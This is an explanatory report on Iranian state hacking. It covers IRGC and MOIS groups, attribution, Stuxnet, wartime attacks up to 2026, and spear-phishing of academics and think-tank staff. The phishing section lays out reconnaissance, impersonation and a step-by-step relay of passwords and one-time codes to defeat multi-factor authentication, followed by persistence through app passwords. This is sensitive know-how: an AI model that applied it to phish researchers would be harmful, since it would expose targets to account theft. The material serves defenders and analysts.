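# Iranian state cyber operations against technology companies, universities and researchers

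## Iran's intelligence services, their hacking groups and the basic terms

Iran runs hacking operations abroad through two competing services. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is a military force that answers to the Supreme Leader, while the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) is a civilian intelligence service that is legally part of the president's government. Groups working for one or the other steal passwords from academics, spy through IT suppliers, wipe company computers, publish private files and tamper with industrial equipment. Their targets include technology companies, universities and researchers, chosen for what they know or because their systems give access to someone else's. Iran expanded these operations after 2010, the year security researchers found Stuxnet, the sabotage software that had damaged its uranium centrifuges. The war that the United States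 and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has killed several of the people in charge and made the services and their hacking groups harder to observe.

### Two services and the Supreme Leader

The Iranian news agency Fars counted at least 16 Iranian bodies that do intelligence work, according to *Despite Infighting and Volatility, Iran Maintains Aggressive Cyber Operations Structure*, a study from about 2020 by the security company Recorded Future. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) matter most for hacking abroad.

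The IRGC has hackers in more than one of its branches. The US State Department names Amir Yaryab as the head of the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command (Greig, *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*, September 2026). American officials say he oversees five groups, including CyberAv3ngers, which attacks industrial equipment, and Shahid Shushtari, which combines hacking with propaganda. Recorded Future (2024) found ties between private contractors and two other parts of the IRGC, the Intelligence Organization and the Quds Force, which is the foreign-operations branch.

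By contrast, a 1983 law set up the MOIS inside the executive, according to The Levant Files' *Iran's Intelligence Overhaul* (2026). In practice, the Guards have often sidelined it. In 1997 or 1998 Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, reportedly raised the IRGC's intelligence arm to a full directorate, and from then on it did much the same work as the ministry. Recorded Future, citing the BBC, lists three later occasions under President Hassan Rouhani when the Guards' intelligence arm overrode the ministry, arresting managers of reformist Telegram channels, members of Rouhani's nuclear negotiating team, and environmental activists.

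In law, the Guards serve the Supreme Leader and the intelligence ministry serves the president. That division is already weaker in practice, and it may soon weaken in law as well. An Israeli strike killed the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, on 18 March 2026, and the government has named no permanent successor. On 29 November the speaker of parliament announced that Mojtaba Khamenei, Ali Khamenei's son and successor, had ordered a shake-up of the intelligence system, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's supreme leader orders intelligence ministry overhaul* (2026). Parliament passed a bill the same day that lets non-clerics serve as intelligence minister, though the Guardian Council, which vets legislation, must still approve it, according to New Vision's *Iran parliament passes bill allowing non-clerics to be intelligence minister* (2026). A version of the draft described by The Levant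 Files would also create two bodies inside the ministry, one for institutional protection and one for ideological affairs, whose heads the Supreme Leader would appoint. *Iran overhauls intelligence ministry on Mojtaba Khamenei's orders* (Porter, 2026) reports that Khamenei is also creating a post for a personal representative.

The services' goals are also less clearly divided than most summaries suggest. Rapid7's *Iran’s Cyber Playbook in the Escalating Regional Conflict* (2026) gives the standard account, in which IRGC groups target people such as diplomats, journalists, researchers and dissidents, and combine spying with influence and disruption. MOIS groups, in this account, tend to seek quiet, lasting access to governments, banks and energy companies.

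The MOIS tends to do patient espionage and the IRGC aggressive attacks, but there are large exceptions. In its study of about 2020, Recorded Future judged that aggressive, ideologically motivated attacks bear the marks of the IRGC. Yet Handala, the name used to claim a destructive attack on an American medical-technology company in March 2026, belongs to the MOIS. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) links its operators to the ministry's counterterrorism division, under a deputy minister, Seyed Yahya Hosseini Panjaki, whom Israeli airstrikes killed in early March. *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026* (Fokker and Fernández Provecho, 2026) reports that an IRGC group called Tortoiseshell spent years copying files from aerospace, defence and telecoms companies, which is the kind of work usually attributed to the ministry.

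The IRGC and MOIS also target the same people. Between June and August 2025, a group posing as think-tank staff wrote to American academics and policy experts who specialise in Iran. Its methods overlapped with those of both IRGC and MOIS groups, and Fokker and Fernández Provecho could not say whether the overlap came from shared servers, shared staff or imitation. The two services are also rivals. An Iranian hacker living in the United States has alleged that the IRGC leaked the identities of MOIS operators to embarrass the ministry, but Recorded Future could not corroborate this.

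### An intrusion from first message to last

**Spear-phishing** means sending a deceptive message written for one chosen person or organisation. For example, a hacker in Tehran who wants the work of a robotics laboratory at a European university might write to a doctoral student there, posing as the organiser of a real conference and complimenting her latest paper. The US Justice Department alleges that three men working for the IRGC ran a spear-phishing campaign from about January 2020, using fraudulent email accounts in the names of prominent Americans.

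After a week of friendly messages, he sends her a link to the conference programme. The link opens a copy of the university's login page. She types her password and then the six-digit code from her phone, because the university requires **multi-factor authentication**, a login that needs something besides a password. The fake page passes both to the real site within seconds, and the hacker gets into her account. This is **credential theft**, taking the passwords, codes or login sessions that let an attacker sign in as someone else. A hardware key would have stopped him because it works only with the real site's address.

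If she had ignored him, he could have tried a few common passwords against every account at the university, which is called **password spraying**. He could also have broken into the system that lets staff work from home by using a **zero-day**, a software flaw that has no fix when attackers first exploit it.

One student's mailbox holds little, but it lets the hacker write to her colleagues from a genuine address, and a technician who knows her opens the next fake login page. The technician works for a **managed service provider**, a company that runs IT systems for many clients, so his login gives access to the university's servers and those of forty other customers. The hacker moves from machine to machine and installs an ordinary remote-support program so he can get back in after somebody changes the password.

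His next step depends on his orders. If he is there to spy, he copies the laboratory's files and leaves quietly. At an AI company he might copy **model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who has them can run the model. If his superiors want a scandal, he carries out a **hack-and-leak**, stealing private emails and publishing them for political effect. If they want damage, he runs a **wiper**, software that destroys data so that machines stop working. He may add a ransom note that nobody intends to honour, which makes the attack **pseudo-ransomware**, an attack that looks like extortion but is meant to destroy or embarrass.

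If the building's cooling system is on the same network, the hacker can also reach its **operational technology (OT)**, the computers that control physical equipment. These include any **programmable logic controller (PLC)**, a small industrial computer that operates one machine or process. For public attacks, the intelligence service supplies a **front persona**, an invented activist or criminal group that claims responsibility.

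### The groups and their many names

Security companies coined most of the names used for Iranian hacking groups. Each company gathers similar intrusions at its own customers into a cluster and names the cluster by its own scheme. CrowdStrike's names for Iranian groups end in "Kitten", Microsoft's in "Sandstorm" and Check Point's in "Manticore", while Mandiant, now part of Google, assigns numbers. Two companies' clusters rarely match exactly, so a group's "other name" often refers to a cluster that overlaps heavily with it but isn't identical.

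Name changes on the Iranian side add to the confusion. Emennet Pasargad has used at least four other company names, according to SecurityWeek, and a Google analyst told CyberScoop that Shahid Shushtari is just the latest name for it.

Sources broadly agree on which agency runs each of the main groups. *Beyond Hacktivism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, places APT33 and APT35 under the IRGC, and OilRig and MuddyWater under the MOIS. Rapid7 makes the same assignments but omits APT33.

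| Group | Service | Other names | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming Kitten | IRGC | APT35, Mint Sandstorm, Educated Manticore | Academics, journalists, diplomats, policy researchers |
| APT42 | IRGC | Part of the Charming Kitten family (boundary disputed) | Dissidents, activists, journalists, senior officials |
| APT33 | IRGC | Elfin, Refined Kitten, Peach Sandstorm | Aerospace, defence, energy |
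| CyberAv3ngers | IRGC, Cyber-Electronic Command | Shahid Kaveh Group, Hydro Kitten, Storm-0784, Bauxite; APT Iran (disputed) | Water, energy and fuel systems |
| Emennet Pasargad | IRGC, Cyber-Electronic Command | Shahid Shushtari, Cotton Sandstorm, Haywire Kitten, Marnanbridge | News media, streaming, shipping, travel, energy, finance |
| Nimbus Manticore | IRGC | UNC1549, Smoke Sandstorm; Tortoiseshell (extent of overlap disputed) | Aerospace, defence, aviation, telecoms |
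| MuddyWater | MOIS | Mango Sandstorm, Seedworm, Static Kitten | Governments, telecoms, finance, infrastructure |
| OilRig | MOIS | APT34, Helix Kitten, Hazel Sandstorm | Middle Eastern governments, telecoms, energy |
| Agrius | MOIS | Pink Sandstorm, Agonizing Serpens, BlackShadow | Israeli companies and universities |
| Handala | MOIS (some lists count it as independent) | A persona of Void Manticore, also called Red Sandstorm and Banished Kitten | Israeli officials and companies, Iranian dissidents, US organisations |
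| Pioneer Kitten | Unsettled | Fox Kitten, Lemon Sandstorm, Parisite | Middle Eastern energy and infrastructure; Israeli and US organisations |

The link to a specific intelligence service is least clear for Pioneer Kitten, which Fokker and Fernández Provecho call state-sponsored without naming a service. The group also earns money from ransomware, which makes it harder to tell whose orders it is following at a given time.

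Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) identifies Handala as a persona of Void Manticore, an actor affiliated with the MOIS, alongside two older personas, Homeland Justice and Karma. The US Justice Department reached the same conclusion in March 2026, when it seized four of the personas' websites. Rapid7 groups Handala with activist collectives that say they sympathise with Iran. Handala describes itself that way too, but there is little other evidence that it is independent.

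Sources also disagree about what "APT Iran" is. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with six other US agencies, gives it as another name for CyberAv3ngers, while Rapid7 lists it among the sympathisers. Nimbus Manticore, whose wartime operations Check Point Research described in a May 2026 report, shares malware and targets with the group other companies call Tortoiseshell, and nobody has convincingly distinguished the two.

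### How investigators decide who did it

**Attribution** is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an attack. It is useful to separate three questions: whether the same people carried out a set of intrusions, whether they work from Iran, and which service gives them orders. The evidence usually gets weaker with each question.

Most inquiries start with infrastructure, meaning the servers and web addresses an attacker uses. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tied the four seized websites to one another through shared leak sites, ranges of internet addresses in Iran, and a common way of working. Investigators look next at tools. Custom malware found in two places suggests one author, or at least one supplier. The commercial remote-support programs that many Iranian groups now favour are much weaker evidence, because anyone can get them.

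Language and working hours can help show where a group operates. Fokker and Fernández Provecho place a new group they call RedKitten in Iran partly because of traces of Farsi in its files and the hours its operators kept. Another group, Infy, was inactive between 8 and 27 January 2026, precisely while Iran's internet was down, which they read as strong circumstantial evidence of state coordination. The timing is certainly good evidence that Infy depends on connections inside Iran, but a blackout would also cut off a private criminal in Tehran.

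For the third question, the most useful evidence often comes from human sources such as defectors, informants, intercepted conversations and leaked paperwork. In December 2025 somebody leaked internal records of Charming Kitten, including spreadsheets of web addresses and payments. The records showed that the group was administered together with Moses Staff, a persona that some researchers had treated as separate. Malware alone could hardly have established that link. Governments hold far more material of this kind than companies do and publish very little of it, so outsiders often have to trust the last step of an official attribution without seeing the evidence.

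The US intelligence agencies' analytic standard rates likelihood and confidence separately. For likelihood, "likely" means roughly 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. Confidence describes how good the evidence is. "High confidence" means that several sources of good quality point the same way, but it does not mean proof. Private companies have adopted these terms, but do not always use the same percentages.

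Recorded Future uses the first scale in its 2026 work on Handala, calling the main persona "almost certainly" attributable to the MOIS. It calls a newer persona, which claimed to have set fire to an Israeli official's car in April, only "likely" the ministry's, based on a shared brand, similar methods and accounts that promote each other's posts. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026) states high confidence that Homeland Justice, Karma and Handala are one MOIS-aligned operation. It cites several converging lines of evidence, including US government statements and other companies' research. Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence if they all relied on the same few facts, though DomainTools also examined internet records and archived posts itself.

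Attribution can fail in three ways. Iranian hackers and contractors work for more than one agency, so an investigator may identify the right people but name the wrong employer. Recorded Future made this point about Iranian groups in 2020 and declined to assign them conclusively to either service. Foreign hackers can also pose as Iranians. In the same study, Recorded Future warned that they might reuse servers once tied to Iranian groups, and it pointed to overlaps in servers and malware between Iranian groups and BlueAlpha, a Russian group. Finally, the Iranian services plant false information.

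Careful agencies limit what they claim about who carried out an attack. In July 2026 the FBI and its partners described new attacks on American industrial controllers that closely resembled the earlier work of CyberAv3ngers, but attributed them only to an "Iranian-affiliated" group.

Most public attributions come from Iran's adversaries, chiefly the American and Israeli governments, and from security companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Many of these companies are based in the United States or Israel. The attributions are still worth taking seriously, since the companies often publish technical details that competitors can check, and rival firms have reached the same conclusions about the main groups. But the reporting is skewed, because these companies mostly see attacks on their own customers and have less to gain from exposing operations by friendly governments.

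Tehran routinely denies such operations. It rejected Albania's accusation over the destructive attacks of 2022 and denied breaking into Donald Trump's presidential campaign in 2024. When US prosecutors announced charges against 17 alleged hackers in August 2026, however, Iran's mission to the United Nations did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The war has made the denials harder to reconcile with what Iranian media print. Recorded Future quotes the *Tehran Times* praising Handala as a "strategic front of the Axis of Resistance", Iran's name for its regional alliance, without saying outright who runs the group.

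## Stuxnet, military crises and the timing of Iranian cyberattacks

Iran suffered a destructive cyberattack several years before it carried out one. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge separates the lighter, fissile form of uranium from the heavier form by spinning uranium gas in a tall, thin rotor. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, had a nominal speed of 1,064 revolutions a second, and up to a tenth of the machines broke each year even without sabotage.

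### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried by an unwitting employee. It then searched for a particular Siemens controller connected to devices that set motor speeds. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis by the security company Symantec, explains that Stuxnet rewrote the code on these controllers and hid the changes from the equipment's operators.

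*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the attack sequence. For 15 minutes Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up towards 1,410 revolutions a second, where the rotor wall moves at about 443 metres a second and the aluminium is close to tearing apart. After 27 days it commanded them to slow almost to a stop for 50 minutes, then returned them to normal speed. The sequence began again after another 27 days. Throughout each attack Stuxnet disabled the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

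The long pauses suggest that the designers wanted centrifuges to fail at a rate Iranian engineers would blame on bad parts. An earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, secretly closed valves on a third of the centrifuge groups in one part of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests a similar motive, since these closures would have damaged many machines without making the operator suspicious.

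The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred this from the reports of UN nuclear inspectors, which showed that Iran replaced roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor drives Stuxnet targeted, and a faulty batch of parts could also explain some of the breakage. *Iran's Cyber Threat*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Anderson and Sadjadpour 2018), states more definitely that Stuxnet destroyed over 1,000 centrifuges and set the programme back by more than a year. But the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking, so any delay has to be measured against what Iran would otherwise have produced.

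### Whether sabotage drove Iran to build offensive units

The main evidence that Iran learned from attacks against it is a top-secret memo that the US National Security Agency (NSA) prepared for its director in April 2013 and Edward Snowden later leaked. According to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), the NSA credited Iran with "a clear ability to learn" from what others had done.

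The NSA's example of an attack that Iran learned from was one on Iran's oil industry, not Stuxnet. In April 2012 a wiper, reportedly deployed by Israel, overwrote hard drives at the oil ministry and the national oil company. Four months later Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the first destructive attack by Iran that the NSA had observed. The similar targets, the shared method and the short gap between the attacks are strong evidence of imitation.

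The case that Stuxnet caused Iran's cyberattacks is weaker. Anderson and Sadjadpour judged in 2018 that an operation of that kind was far beyond Iranian hackers, so Iran had not learned to copy it. Stuxnet could still have persuaded Iran's leaders to spend money on hacking. Iran set up a Cyber Defence Command in November 2010, five months after researchers found Stuxnet, though the command's stated job was protection. Iranian officials also had reason to expect more attacks. According to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015), they discovered further American hacking tools in 2012, and the United States and Britain worked together to contain the damage from the discovery.

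Iran had already built these units when the later sabotage began, but the attacks gave it reasons to keep them. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow appeared in 2021, posing as Iranian dissidents. It disrupted the railways that July and later stopped most of the country's petrol stations from taking payments. In June 2022 it tampered with the controls of a steel mill, which spilled molten metal and caught fire. Two unnamed American defence officials attributed the petrol-station attack to Israel, which has never confirmed a link to the group.

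Anderson and Sadjadpour argue that Iran's first cyber operations grew out of the government's fear of its own citizens. They find little sign of state-aligned hacking before 2007 and treat the protests over the disputed election of June 2009 as the turning point. Hackers loyal to the government knocked opposition websites offline and sent protesters malware disguised as plans for the next march. In December 2009, six months before Stuxnet became publicly known, a group called the Iranian Cyber Army defaced Twitter. In 2011 an Iranian hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. The breach let the government spy on Gmail users inside Iran.

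Iranian hackers also reused tools from the domestic campaign abroad, destroying data at Saudi government institutions with malware that had earlier been used to spy on the 2009 protesters. Anderson and Sadjadpour drew mostly on attacks against activists and non-governmental organisations, so they were likely to see a lot of domestic spying. Even so, the dates support their view that domestic repression came first. Repression probably produced the hackers and much of their software, while foreign sabotage gave them a reason to carry out destructive attacks abroad, and the wiper used against Iran's oil industry gave them a model.

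### The attacks on American banks

In 2012 and 2013 Iranian hackers repeatedly made the websites of American banks unreachable with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with so much traffic that real customers cannot get through. According to Anderson and Sadjadpour, a few young computer experts broke into thousands of ordinary websites that ran insecure software and used the sites' combined bandwidth. The traffic overwhelmed the banks' equipment and caused unforeseen software failures. The harm was lost access and the cost of defence, since DDoS attacks do not steal or destroy data.

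In March 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven men who worked for ITSecTeam and Mersad, two Iranian companies that prosecutors said did work for the IRGC. The indictment alleged at least 176 days of attacks on 46 victims, most of them financial companies. It also helps clarify when the campaign began, which the NSA memo dates to August 2012 and Anderson and Sadjadpour date to September. According to the prosecutors, sporadic attacks began in December 2011, became almost weekly in September 2012 and continued until the middle of 2013.

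Estimates of the attacks' cost differ by a factor of about ten. The prosecutors put spending on fending them off at tens of millions of dollars, while Anderson and Sadjadpour put the damage at hundreds of millions. The larger figure may include lost business, but the smaller one has a clearer basis.

A front persona, the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters, claimed the attacks were a protest against an anti-Islamic film on YouTube. The NSA had intercepted communications indicating that the attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. Western sanctions had cut many Iranian banks off from the international payments network in March 2012, which may be why Iran chose to target banks.

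### Four crises since 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of the Quds Force. Hackers defaced the website of a US government library programme the next day, but American officials could not confirm that the Iranian state was involved. Prosecutors later charged an Iranian aged about 19 with defacing some 51 American websites in revenge. The defacements were a nuisance that the owners could repair quickly. Iran's serious response came on 8 January, when it fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, leaving more than 100 American soldiers with brain injuries.

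Iran's hackers seem to have been unprepared when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, starting the Gaza war. In a February 2024 report, Microsoft described their early wartime activity as reactive and often misleading. Microsoft counted nine Iranian groups active against Israel in the first week and 14 about a week later. On 18 October, an IRGC unit attacked Israeli security cameras and claimed to have footage from the Nevatim air base, but the footage came from a street called Nevatim in a town north of Tel Aviv. In late November, CyberAv3ngers tampered with Israeli-made controllers at American water utilities, with little physical effect.

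The twelve-day war began on 13 June 2025, when Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* cites a count by the security company Radware that cyberattacks on Israel rose by 700 per cent after the strikes. The count doesn't measure the damage those attacks did. According to *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, activists sympathetic to Iran carried out most of the reported website defacements and data leaks.

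The most destructive hacking of that war hit Iran. On 17 June Predatory Sparrow disrupted the state-owned Bank Sepah and claimed to have destroyed its data. A day later it took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and sent the money to addresses where nobody can recover it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, judged the impact of cyber activity on both sides "markedly limited".

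When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they killed Ali Khamenei and used cyber operations to disrupt Iranian communications and sensors. Someone, probably Israel, also hacked a prayer app with more than five million downloads and used it to urge members of Iran's armed forces to defect. Internet traffic in Iran fell to between 1 and 4 per cent of normal, largely because the government shut the network down.

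Iran's sympathisers abroad were less affected. Within 24 hours they had set up an "Electronic Operations Room" to coordinate some 60 activist groups. Most of their operations, such as DDoS attacks and defacements, were brief and required few resources. The first major attack on an American company, the data destruction at Stryker, became public on 12 March, twelve days into the war.

A ceasefire began on 8 April and collapsed on 8 July, after several breaches and a memorandum to end the war. On 26 and 27 July hackers attacked about 36 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and a preliminary American assessment pointed to Iran. In November France blamed the IRGC for attacks on refrigeration that hit supermarkets and blood banks, according to *Could Iran-linked cyberattacks reach Europe’s homes and critical infrastructure?* (Gornall, 2026). The United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity chief said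 that Iran had used wipers against the country during the conflict, according to *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (Al Shouk, 2026).

### Preparation before the 2026 strikes

Some Iranian groups may have been preparing for months. SecurityWeek's *Iran Readied Cyberattack Capabilities for Response Prior to Epic Fury* describes a study by Augur Security, a company that tracks the servers attackers use. Augur found that several groups linked to the MOIS or the IRGC had expanded their infrastructure in the six months before the war. They rented capacity through layers of hosting firms and shell companies registered in countries such as the United States, Britain and Moldova, which hides the Iranian connection and keeps the servers out of reach of airstrikes.

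Augur's most specific example is MuddyWater, the MOIS espionage group. In mid-September 2025, Augur flagged seven blocks of internet addresses linked to the group within 72 hours. The company has only medium confidence that this was preparation for a war, which seems right, because the build-up came more than five months before the strikes and a group that spies all year needs new servers anyway. But Iran had just been through one war and had good reason to plan for another. Augur found no particular build-up by Handala, the persona behind the Stryker attack, so its data would have given little warning of the most damaging operation of the war's first weeks.

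Intrusions already under way are stronger evidence than rented servers. Rapid7 cites reports that from early February 2026 MuddyWater was inside the networks of an American bank, an American airport, a non-profit organisation and a software company with operations in Israel. In several cases it installed a previously unknown backdoor, a hidden program that lets the intruder return. Such access can be used for spying or for later sabotage, and the access alone does not show which Iran intended.

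### Retaliation, substitution and noise

Anderson and Sadjadpour describe Iran's disruptive attacks as restrained, tit-for-tat exchanges in which it answers hacking with hacking. This fits the events of 2012 well, when Iran responded to a wiper attack with one of its own and to the sabotage of its nuclear programme by disrupting American banks. It fits later cases badly. Iran attacked Las Vegas Sands in 2014 after the casino company's owner called for the use of force against Iran, and Albania's government in 2022 because the country sheltered Iranian dissidents, though neither victim had hacked Iran. In October 2023 the trigger was the war between Israel and Hamas, not an attack on Iran, and in 2020 and 2026 it was an airstrike. Iran can usually point to a grievance, but that is not much use for predicting the target.

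Iran has not generally used cyberattacks as a substitute for military force. It did so in 2012 and 2013, when it wanted to hurt the United States without starting a war, but when it was bombed in 2025 and 2026, it fired missiles straight away. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* gives a practical reason: a sophisticated destructive cyberattack takes months to prepare for one target and loses much of its value once used, while a missile is ready immediately. When Iran wanted to disable cloud computing in the Gulf in March, it damaged three Amazon data centres with drones.

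Iran's use of cyberattacks probably depends more on how far away the target is than on whether Iran is at war. Iran can hit Dubai with a drone, but it has no missile that can reach Minnesota, and hacking is one of the few ways it can do damage there. In August, after the attacks on American water systems, Iran warned of hacks and cuts to the global internet if US strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). CSIS's *What Are the Unintended Consequences of the U.S.-Iran Conflict* raises the possibility that the war will push Iran away from military action and towards hacking, sabotage and influence operations. If Iran comes out of the war with fewer missiles and the same grievances, it could substitute cyberattacks for military force more than it has so far.

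The view that wartime hacking generally has little effect is well supported. CSIS argued early in the war that Iranian cyberattacks create publicity and short-term disruption but were unlikely to change its course, and so far they have not. The US government still took a similar view of their effects in November. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security secretary, said in written testimony that earlier incidents had largely caused limited, local disruption through poorly secured industrial controls. He did not connect Iran to that month's air-traffic and banking failures, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence of hostile action in them.

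But early assessments were bound to find little if serious attacks take months to prepare, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 came in July or later. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026), reported in November that officials and defence experts saw Iran moving to physically harmful attacks on a wider range of targets. Preparation time may not fully explain the delay, because badly secured water controllers are easy to attack and Iran could have hit them in March. Damaged command structures, the blackout and the spring ceasefire may all have contributed.

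Counts of public incidents also leave out operations that attract little notice. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* lists the hacking of security cameras in Israel among operations meant to assess bomb damage or guide strikes. Such hacking doesn't cause an outage or lead to a boastful post online, but it may have been more useful to Iran's armed forces than anything else the country's hackers did in the war.

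## Phishing of academics, think tanks and policy staff

Iran's disruptive attacks tend to follow military crises, but its phishing of scholars continues between them. Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026) reports that Charming Kitten tried to steal the password of someone at an American think tank on 8 March 2026, in the second week of the war. The group had begun emailing the target before the first strikes. A crisis can still change whom the group targets. Google Threat Analysis Group's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, U.S* (2024) reports that the group increased its phishing of Israeli diplomats, academics and people with military connections in April 2024, the month Iran and Israel first fired directly on each other's territory.

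Proofpoint, an email-security company, calls the group TA453, and Google and Mandiant report much the same activity under the name APT42. Mandiant and Check Point believe the group works for the IRGC's Intelligence Organization, which watches for foreign threats and for unrest at home. That job explains the choice of targets, since an academic who studies Iran may know what a foreign government is thinking and may also know dissidents.

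### From the first email to the mailbox

The operators start by researching one person. Google found them using marketing and social-media tools to look up a target's private email addresses. They then try and fail to log in or reset the password, and learn from the provider's response which second factor protects the account. In some cases they found that a target approved logins through a phone prompt, and they added that step to their phishing software. They also work out where the target is so that they can log in from the same region.

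Next they borrow an identity, usually that of a real scholar, journalist or event organiser. In 2024 the group posed as the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, sending email under a real researcher's name from an address that did not belong to the institute. It also registers web addresses that differ from genuine ones by a letter or an ending. *Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024), a study for Mandiant, lists imitations of the Aspen Institute, *The Washington Post* and *The Economist*. It reports no sign that the group had broken into the news outlets it copied. In mid-2022 the operators put at least two false personas on a single email thread, according to Security Affairs' *Iran-linked TA453 used new Multi-Persona Impersonation technique in recent attacks*. Seeing two apparent colleagues discuss a project gives a target less reason to doubt that either is real.

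The first messages are harmless. An operator posing as a journalist asks for a comment, or one posing as a research fellow offers a place on a panel. An email with no link or attachment gives a spam filter little to examine, and each ordinary reply makes the next one easier to trust. Rozmann and colleagues found that this stage sometimes lasted several weeks. The operators often send a real document, such as a conference programme or a meeting proposal, before they send anything dangerous.

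The operators then send a link that asks the target to sign in, perhaps to join a video call or open a second document. Sometimes they build the first page with Google's website service, so the link starts with a genuine Google address. Clicking on that page leads to the false login. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes the software behind these login pages. The operators ask for the target's email address beforehand, and the page opens with it filled in, as a real Google page often does. The software also records every keystroke, so the operators get a password as soon as the target types it, even if the target never submits it.

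A password alone is not enough if the account has multi-factor authentication, so the operators run a real login at the same time as the false one:

1. The target types her password into the false page, and the operators enter it on the real site.
2. The real site asks for a second factor, for example a code that it texts to her phone.
3. The operators make the false page show the matching request. She is expecting it, because she thinks she is logging in.
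4. She types the code, the operators pass it on before it expires, and the real site lets them in.

Once inside an account, the operators make sure they can return. Google saw them change the recovery email address and create app passwords, which let older mail programs log in without a second factor. In one intrusion, Rozmann and colleagues found that the group had created an app password but apparently never used it. In another, the operators selected the ordinary option to stay signed in.

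During 2022 and 2023 the group took documents from the Microsoft cloud accounts of legal-services firms and non-governmental organisations in the United States and Britain. The operators read Outlook mail, downloaded files from OneDrive and used the victim's remote-working system to look for shared folders on the internal network. They searched for papers on Iran, the Persian Gulf, the wider Middle East and the war in Ukraine. Then they packed what they wanted into password-protected archives and cleared the browser history. They mostly used built-in Microsoft features and freely available tools, which left little malware for security software to detect. Mandiant could still identify the group because it reused web addresses from its other phishing and its searches were so specific to Iran.

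### Why researchers answer, and why the group prefers private accounts

Replying to strangers is part of a researcher's job. Journalists, students and conference organisers write without an introduction, and many use free email accounts. A university staff page lists a scholar's publications and interests, which gives operators enough information to invent an event she would want to attend. If they pose as a real person, a quick search will confirm that the person exists and has the career they describe. Asking for further proof of identity is awkward, because it risks offending a potentially useful colleague.

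Targets sometimes catch these attempts. In 2024, suspected Iranian agents posing as The Jerusalem Post emailed Eylon Levy, a former Israeli government spokesman, but their poor Hebrew gave them away. Bad grammar is a weaker clue now that attackers can have AI write their messages. A request to sign in is a better warning, and one of the Israelis approached in 2025 refused to use a link because it required signing in. The method is not unique to Iran. Markovic (2026) reports in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that Chinese hackers posed as a former White House official and an economist to get into the cloud accounts of American specialists.

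Google says the group targets private accounts because they may lack the multi-factor authentication and other protections that employers commonly impose. Private accounts are probably also attractive because no security department watches them for strange logins, and they may hold many years of correspondence from several jobs. Academics and policy staff also mix work and private email, so a draft paper or a diplomat's private phone number may sit in a Gmail account that no employer controls.

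Hackers also sometimes move from a target's work device to a personal one. On 15 September 2026, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands warned about Iranian state malware called CHOSEN BRICK. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Iranian Cyber Targeting of Dissidents, Activists and Journalists* (2026), the operators often contact targets on their work devices first. If the file they send won't open there, or the risk of detection seems too high, they ask the target to open it on a personal computer. Hackers still attack work accounts when the documents they want are there, as the Microsoft cloud intrusions showed.

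### Campaigns from 2021 to 2026

In early 2021 the group posed as a teaching fellow at SOAS, University of London, and invited Middle East specialists to an online conference on American security policy in the region. Proofpoint's *Operation SpoofedScholars* found that the group had approached senior think-tank staff, professors and journalists at fewer than ten organisations. When one target avoided a phone call and insisted on a written proposal, the operators sent one.

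Targets who stayed interested received a personal registration link to the real website of the SOAS radio station, which the operators had broken into, so checking the address would not have exposed the deception. The page offered a choice of email providers to sign in with. The operators insisted that targets log on while the operators were online, and Proofpoint concluded that they planned to test each password by hand as it arrived. Later they impersonated a second SOAS scholar and began sending links after less conversation. Proofpoint did not report how many people gave up their passwords.

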